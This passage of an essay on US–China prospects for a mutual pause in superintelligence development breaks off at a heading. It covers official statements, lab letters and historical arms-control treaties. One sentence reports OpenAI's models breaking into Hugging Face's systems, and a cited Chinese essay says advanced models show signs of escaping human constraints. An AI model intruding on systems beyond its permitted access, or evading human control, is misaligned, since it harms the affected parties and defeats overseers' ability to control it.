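Chinese models have also become much better. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth in a comparison of 189 models by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Chinese-language essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026) cites this result and concludes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing.

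None of this shows that the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The most dangerous fiction*, a 2026 book chapter, that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and broadly agree. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or find that China is obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They add that much of the lobbying about the Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, which have inside knowledge and a commercial interest in the government's response. The Air Force was in a similar position in the 1950s.

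China's leaders have so far seemed more interested in using AI in particular industries than in pursuing superintelligence. An introduction to Di's essay *China's AI Strategy* contrasts this approach with a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in the United States. Di, a Chinese scholar, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. A government that believed its rival was wasting its money would have little reason to copy it. Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly take human-level AI seriously but do not yet expect AI far beyond it.

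China may not have chosen these priorities freely, however. The Council on Foreign Relations describes China's strategy as different "by choice or by necessity", and calls the argument that large language models are not the best path "self-serving". American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. If a chip shortage is keeping China from racing, its present restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips.

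A company could also come close to superintelligence without aiming for it. Zhipu, for example, could automate its research just to save money and keep up with competitors. People who fear automated AI research would consider that dangerous, whatever the company's motive or the government's strategy.

### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Chinese leaders have warned for years that AI could escape human control. MIRI, whose researchers wrote one of the draft treaties, collected such warnings in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI wants a treaty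 and chose statements that make one look possible, so its list is not a balanced sample, but the quotations are from public statements by senior officials.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to Thibodeau, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

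The rest of the essay offers less hope for a capability ban. Qing Yuan never proposes slowing down, and wants governments to leave room for industry to innovate. The essay blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for repeated export controls and for exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. It recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Some readers also think the essay expresses the journal's own view and doesn't reflect a change in policy.

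Xi raised the subject himself three days later. Meeting Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A state could accept that goal and still build superintelligence if it believed it could control the result.

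It is therefore reasonable to think that parts of the Chinese leadership take loss of control seriously, but that does not settle what China would do if the United States stopped. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the common belief that China would race on alone "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about AI in the two countries. He could be right, but China's present behaviour is only indirect evidence for it, because a country content to follow a few months behind the leader would look much the same today whether it would stop when the leader stopped or take the chance to go ahead.

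### How the United States looks from Beijing

A Chinese official would find it easier to argue that the United States is racing. In July 2025, Trump announced that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", as Axios reported in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. In May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog it". Fudan University quotes this remark in an account of American efforts to keep advanced chips from China.

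Zhou describes a US government that treats AI as a tool of national security and is drawing closer to the companies that build it. His examples are the $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan and a proposal for leading AI companies to place about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. But he also mentions that the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he takes as a sign of deep contradictions over who controls AI.

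American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government intent on winning would be unlikely to do. The US government has also held back its own companies. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its most advanced models for several weeks in summer 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones.

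Some Chinese commentators see the United States as careless more than ruthless. In *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) blamed the July break-in by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems on an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Zhong Yan also insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer to such risks. A government with that attitude might welcome strict safety rules and still reject a capability ban.

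Even American warnings about AI can look suspicious from Beijing. In a May 2026 report, Anthropic argued that advanced chips remain essential for training the best models and warned that loopholes in the export controls could help Chinese laboratories come within a few months of American ones. A few weeks later, the company argued for a joint, verifiable pause. Anthropic may sincerely want both a safer world and an American lead, but a Chinese official could easily conclude that it wants China to stop while China is behind. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's later warnings seriously but cautions against using them as a pretext to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

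Trump's choice of words also makes American plans harder to interpret. On September 29, he ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A Chinese analyst who searched those documents for signs of a superintelligence programme would now find the term even in papers about ordinary software.

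### The companies ask for a way to slow down

People inside the American laboratories described their own expectations unusually directly in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026. It had more than 1,100 signatures at first, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, and gained several hundred more. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a first-day count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's employees listed on LinkedIn. Meta's chief scientist also signed, but Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

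The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked for help developing those tools but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which was less than many headlines suggested. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, complained that the letter made the danger sound far milder than many experts believe it to be.

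Their bosses went further in September. Amodei said Anthropic and its competitors must slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work, and asked Washington for an exemption from competition law so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, also agreed.

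Trump answered on September 13 that "guardrails" were possible, but he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins with AI wins". Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi in Washington, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for not cooperating with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

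The companies say they would slow down if their rivals did too, but Trump's stated reasons, that the danger is imaginary and that America is winning, don't depend on China refusing to stop. If he meant what he said, better information about Chinese intentions would not have changed his mind. His position may not be fixed, however. On November 20, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "joint guardrails".

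### Could the leaders simply agree?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, suspects that people exaggerate the difficulty of coordinating a pause. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she notes that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all described AI as a huge danger while racing to build it. These men are rich, powerful and used to getting difficult things done, and one was a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. Grace asks whether they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to police a pause, if they decided together that they wanted one.

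The four would need China's leader too, and Grace considers what might prevent this: none of them has his phone number, he would refuse to talk, he is beyond reason, or he wants nothing they could offer. She finds none of these very plausible and concludes that the four are not trying as hard as they could.

The best reply is that the obstacle is what the American and Chinese governments want, which a phone call would not change. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through an international agreement, because it hosts many of the largest companies and could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

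Both halves of this reply are open to question. American law cannot restrain Chinese laboratories, so a US government that feared a Chinese accident would have a reason to want an agreement. The Chinese objection is to one intrusive kind of inspection, and an agreement could perhaps rely on others. Still, the reply points to a gap in Grace's argument. The company heads can promise to restrain their own laboratories, but they cannot promise that Washington will accept a treaty or that Beijing will open its data centres.

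Events in September partly tested the view that agreement among the laboratories would be enough, and they count against it. Three of the four men Grace named publicly agreed to slow down, but the president dismissed the idea within days. Amodei did not think the companies could coordinate safely without an exemption from competition law. However, a few public statements are much less than the determined bargaining Grace had in mind, and Trump's change of tone in November suggests that a president's refusal need not be final.

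### Why actions are better evidence than words

Public statements are weak evidence of what a state will do because they are easy to make. A state that sincerely wants mutual restraint will say that AI must remain under human control, but a state that plans to cheat will say the same thing, since it may reassure a rival or persuade the rival to slow down.

We can calculate the effect with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is sincere. It expects a sincere rival to make a reassuring speech 95% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time. After hearing the speech, it should raise its estimate to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Suppose that instead of making a speech, the rival does something expensive, which a sincere state would do 60% of the time and an insincere one only 10%. The estimate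 should then rise from 50% to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. In the example with C = 100, a country should refrain only if it is at least 87.5% confident in its rival, so 86% is not quite enough. A second, independent action of the same kind would raise the estimate to 97%. These percentages are invented, but a speech will change a careful government's estimate very little whenever sincere and insincere states are almost equally likely to make it.

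Boasts about racing can be just as unreliable. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile production to frighten the Americans. Alibaba's roadmap impressed investors, so the company would have had a reason to present it whether or not its engineers knew how to build superintelligence. American companies also have a reason to exaggerate China's progress when they want money or lighter regulation from Washington.

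The intended audience makes some statements more informative than others. *Qiushi* is written in Chinese and mainly for Party officials, so its warning is harder to dismiss as a message to foreigners than a speech at the United Nations is. Trump was hardly trying to reassure Beijing so that it would stop when he told reporters that America would not slow down, although he may have been bargaining. The laboratories' September promises to admit outside evaluators are more informative than the July letter because others will be able to see whether the companies keep them.

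The best evidence that a country is not secretly racing would be behaviour that makes little sense if it were. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the weights of their leading models, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. A government that expected these models to bring it world domination would probably not allow this. The evidence is imperfect, because publishing also helps win customers from more expensive American competitors, and a company could publish one model while keeping a better one. Warning signs would include a sudden end to publication, new restrictions on what AI researchers may publish or where they may travel, a state takeover of the leading laboratories, or the concentration of scarce chips in a single secret project.

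A government could reassure its rivals by passing binding limits on its own companies, or by visibly giving up a large training run that it could afford. Neither the United States nor China had done either by early December 2026, so each still has to estimate the other's intentions mostly from speeches, company announcements and spending on equipment that could serve several purposes. Conant had even less evidence in 1942, when he inferred a German lead from Germany's early start and the talent of its physicists.

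## Which bans on dangerous technologies held, and which failed?

Governments that tried to ban earlier dangerous technologies also had to guess what their rivals would do. Attempts to stop the atomic bomb in 1946 and the hydrogen bomb in 1952 produced no binding agreement. Five later attempts led to treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemical weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding lasers. The results of these treaties vary widely, and it is often hard to tell whether states held back because of the treaty or because they had little use for the technology.

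### The Baruch Plan (1946)

Early in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee drew up a plan for the country to give them up. A United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, with fuel from the Authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would end up with all of them if the system broke down.

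Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, made it harsher by demanding "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing that punishment. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs at the end. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months of the treaty taking effect. His proposal also kept the veto.

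Neither government expected much from the other. Many American officials thought they could risk failure, because they believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. One American war plan assumed that the American monopoly on the bomb would probably last until 1956. According to an account published by OSTI, the US energy department's document archive, Washington also feared the Soviet army in Europe and wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent while American troops went home.

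In August 1945, Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who concluded forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" and understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

Checking compliance was a problem for both sides. The committee believed that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so it wanted the Authority to own the dangerous plants. But a survey of Soviet plants and mines would also have produced a list of targets. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, so the Soviets had reason to worry. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required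 it to give up both immediately.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

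Historians disagree about how sincere the offers were. Some think Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, though the earlier committee seems to have believed that its version could work. Stalin's files show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. According to the Wilson Center's account, this does not show that he wanted an agreement. A Soviet scientist had recently complained that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification.

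Scholars agree more widely that the plan had little chance. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945. Most historians believe Stalin would have built the bomb whatever Truman did, in which case reassurance could not have stopped him.

Today no international body owns the world's nuclear material. According to a history from the American weapons plant Y-12, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on inspections, the method that the 1946 committee distrusted. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, has expired.

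### The hydrogen bomb standstill (1952)

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and it can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. By the spring of 1952, no country had yet tested a full-scale one. The proposal not to test one is the closest precedent for stopping a dangerous capability before it exists.

Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the Second World War, suggested that the United States tell the Soviets it would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same. The US Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record his suggestion, which came up in a panel of State Department advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Both countries could have continued their research, but neither could have been sure that its design worked.

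The panel expected an American test to speed up the Soviet programme by proving that a hydrogen bomb was possible and giving the Soviet Union an urgent reason to match it. It also thought the United States could risk trusting the Soviets because it had far more atomic bombs. Paul Nitze, who directed the State Department's policy planning, expected the Soviets to use a standstill to catch up and then test. He hoped that an American hydrogen bomb would instead frighten them into accepting disarmament.

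Bush's proposal needed no inspectors, because a hydrogen bomb test was too large to hide. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific. Nitze objected that this kind of monitoring might not always work and that the Soviets would never admit inspectors if it failed. An AI treaty would be harder to monitor from the start, because a training run releases no radioactive dust for other countries to collect.

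The proposal never reached Moscow. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett dismissed it in October 1952, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. On November 1, the United States exploded a device with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, destroying the Pacific island it stood on. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

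An essay in The New York Review of Books found no sign that the Soviet government ever hesitated about trying to build a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence that the Soviet Union would have continued its research, but it doesn't show whether the Soviets would have tested first. Stalin died in March 1953, and nobody knows what his successors would have done if an agreement had already been in place.

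It is also unclear how much the United States would have risked by waiting. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in 1976 that it could have safely postponed the test, because its atomic arsenal would have protected it while it caught up. The test may even have helped the Soviet programme. Researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argue that the fallout may have revealed that the design depended on strongly compressing the fuel. They found that British scientists learned this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Other scholars doubt that Soviet equipment was good enough in 1952 to learn this from fallout.

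All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers now have hydrogen bombs, and North Korea says it does too. Countries agreed to test bans only after the weapon existed, so those bans don't show whether Stalin would have accepted one before the first test, as Vannevar Bush wanted to propose.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. In return for the other parties forgoing these weapons, the five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and every party may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations.

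In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. India's test in 1974 made seven, and Pakistan and North Korea had brought the total to nine by 2026. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

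This comparison may overstate the treaty's success, because Kennedy was warning about what would happen without an agreement, and forecasters in his day often counted every country that could build a bomb, though many never decided to. Sweden studied nuclear weapons seriously in the 1950s and gave up the idea in the 1960s, partly because of the cost. West Germany and Japan had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, some of which the United States could have applied without a treaty.

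Still, the treaty gave undecided states a way to hold back together. A country that might have built a bomb because it expected its neighbour to build one could see that neighbour make a binding promise and accept inspections. Historians disagree about how often this was decisive. The states most willing to join were often those that least wanted the weapon, so the number of members is a poor measure of how many states the treaty restrained.

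The IAEA checks that non-nuclear states do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. At first it concentrated on the sites and materials that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret programme, partly at sites next to those they had been visiting. In 1997, the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

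North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. It announced its withdrawal the next year, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. When North Korea quit the treaty in January 2003, it claimed that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. Other parties disputed this but could not make North Korea return, and it now has perhaps 50 warheads. Inspectors had discovered the cheating more than a decade before North Korea's first nuclear test, so the failure was mainly one of enforcement.

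The bargain with the non-nuclear states is also under strain. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the five recognised nuclear powers have no agreed plan to eliminate the rest. In May 2026, the parties' five-yearly review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Negotiators also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's illegal programme, apparently because Russia objected. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked a more modest agreement on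 improving the review process.

Iran is the most urgent test of the treaty. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, but it has kept them out of the bombed ones and has not updated its reports on its nuclear material. In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which can veto any action, voted against reporting Iran.

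Iranian politicians have also threatened to leave the NPT. A parliamentary spokesman wrote in March, a month after a new round of American and Israeli strikes began, that the treaty "has had no benefit for us", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) think threatening to leave may be more useful to Iran than leaving. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of parliament were still debating the matter in November. Supporters of leaving can point out that two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran while it was a party to the treaty, whereas North Korea left, built its bombs and has not been attacked. Opponents can reply that leaving would invite more strikes long before Iran had a usable arsenal.

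### The Biological Weapons Convention (1972)

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether it breaks the rules can depend on how much it keeps and why.

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore preferred to give up the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it was more willing to accept the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention even though it could not verify Soviet compliance.

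Soviet officials doubted that a rival would voluntarily give up such a programme. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons organisation, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. In the 1960s it used a double agent to give the Soviet Union false information about American nerve gas research. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, later reported that the United States had used another operation to suggest that it was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme.

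The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

The Soviet biological weapons programme grew enormously after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In the early 1970s, the government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons. It and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not understand the scale of the programme until the senior Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military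 had caused the outbreak, and he ordered the offensive work to end.

It is hard to say how much it mattered that the Soviets did not believe the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. Soviet scientists had other reasons to expand their own. Leading biologists persuaded the government that genetic engineering would produce new weapons and that the country was falling behind, which also brought money to their laboratories. Some historians therefore see the supposed American programme as more an excuse than a cause. Alibek seems to have believed in it, though, until he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and concluded that the programme had ended. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that said otherwise. Visits in the 1970s might have removed one argument for the Soviet programme, but the people who ran it would probably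 still have wanted to expand it.

Nearly 190 states now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. Many states have never wanted these weapons, which are hard to control and can infect the attacker's own side. The convention still has no inspectorate, because the United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001 and later talks have not produced a replacement. In recent years the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes. Russia denies this, and the convention gives other members no reliable way to check.

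### The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every party from keeping chemical weapons and, unlike the biological treaty, requires states to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under inspection.

By the time negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles, had good reason to expect restraint from each other. They had exchanged data on their arsenals and agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of what they had. American sceptics worried more about smaller states. In the 1997 Senate debate on ratification, opponents argued that the most dangerous governments would stay out or cheat. Supporters replied that the United States was going to destroy its own weapons anyway and might as well oblige others to do the same.

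The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared weapons sites and also visits ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of nerve agents have peaceful uses. A member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site on another member's territory, but none has ever done so. A failed search would embarrass the accuser, and other governments may fear being inspected next.

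Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

Some states kept chemical weapons they had not declared. Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined under a deal between Washington and Moscow. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018.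 In 2021, the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights, a much milder penalty than the threatened air strikes that had led it to join.

Russia also appears to have kept some chemical weapons capability. Britain blamed the Russian state for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 with Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The United States has since accused Russian troops of using a choking agent, chloropicrin, in Ukraine. Russia denies both charges.

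Some of the destruction would probably have happened without the convention. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile in 1985, before the treaty, because the old munitions were leaking and had little military value. The convention extended this to newer weapons and set a deadline, while Western money helped Russia meet its own obligations. Most armies had lost interest in gas by then, since modern troops have protective equipment and conventional weapons are more reliable. The convention has been least effective with governments fighting people without gas masks, because chemical weapons remained attractive to them.

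The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, which is almost every country, but Egypt and North Korea have never joined. The Syrian government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has promised to help find what he concealed. The OPCW has estimated that more than 100 sites may be involved.

### The Montreal Protocol (1987)

The Montreal Protocol restricts the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original text only required countries to halve CFCs by the end of the century. Within five years, the parties decided that rich countries should stop producing them by 1996. Developing countries received ten more years and a fund to help pay for the change.

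The United States and Europe each suspected the other of seeking a commercial advantage. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its chemical companies feared that further American rules would leave the market to European competitors. When DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, some Europeans concluded that it must have secretly developed substitutes. But DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and was only starting again. It knew of promising chemicals, but none was ready to replace CFCs in most uses.

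However, a country could gain by acting alone, unlike a state in an arms race. American officials estimated that ozone loss would cause so much skin cancer and other damage that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. Similarly, in the two-country example with C = 500, refraining is best whatever the rival does. But a country that valued the ozone layer less, or hoped to attract the CFC industry, still had a reason to stay out of the treaty.

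The drafters dealt with this by restricting trade. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force and stop exporting to them from 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out would therefore have trouble buying the chemicals or selling its refrigerators, increasingly so as more of its trading partners joined. The protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so these limits covered most of the market from the start. South Korea, which exported many goods made with CFCs, joined in 1992.

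Compliance with the Montreal Protocol depends mainly on reports from governments, but scientists can check total emissions by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. The system worked, but the cheating had gone on for years before scientists reported it.

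Historians disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs made the Montreal Protocol possible or the protocol led companies to develop them, and both are partly true. In 1987, companies knew enough to expect that they could replace CFCs at a bearable cost, and they then invested in substitutes because they were certain the CFC market would shrink. Unlike a weapon that nobody wants, CFCs were useful and profitable. But a ban on superintelligence would differ from the CFC ban because no safer product with the same benefits is known.

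As of 2026, every UN member state is a party to the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Since 2019, an amendment has also limited hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

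### The protocol on blinding lasers (1995)

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to a protocol that bans using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol does not forbid states to develop or own these weapons, so it does not ban the capability itself. It also permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and it doesn't cover blindness that occurs as a side effect of aiming a laser at a rangefinder or a missile.

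Several armies had been working on blinding lasers. At arms fairs in 1995, a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser for sale, the ZM-87, as able to injure eyes two to three kilometres away. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to find and disable enemy optical equipment, and the laser could also have blinded the person looking through that equipment. The Pentagon had long resisted a ban because it wanted to protect other military lasers. But if blinding weapons became cheap and common, American soldiers and pilots would be among the victims. In September 1995, the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the army cancelled its rifle-mounted system the next month.

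The protocol doesn't provide for inspections, and checking would be difficult because a laser designed to dazzle may blind someone at a shorter range. Even so, no state is known to have used blinding lasers widely in war. China reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000, after building about 22. Some incidents have raised suspicion. In 2018, the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two of its airmen, but China denied it.

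Supporters often cite the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. The timing supports this, since a Chinese model was already on sale and an American one was close to production. But armies gave up little by accepting the ban. A laser needs a clear line of sight and works poorly through smoke or fog, and a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind them can usually shoot them instead. Dazzling lasers, which remained legal, served much of the same purpose. The campaign against blinding lasers also made them seem especially cruel, so it is hard to tell how much the ban owes to moral revulsion and how much to a lack of military interest.

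More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States and China. Lasers have meanwhile become much more useful to armies. Israel and Britain have developed powerful ones to shoot down drones and other aerial targets. The protocol permits these because they are not meant to blind people, although a stray reflection could still blind someone.

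## What separates the bans that held from those that failed?

Armies gave up little when governments banned blinding lasers, so the success of that ban is a poor guide to harder cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries to give up more, but historians can't observe which countries would have built the bomb without it. Social scientists have tried to address this problem by comparing many treaties, or by comparing countries inside and outside a single treaty.

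### Do treaties change what states do?

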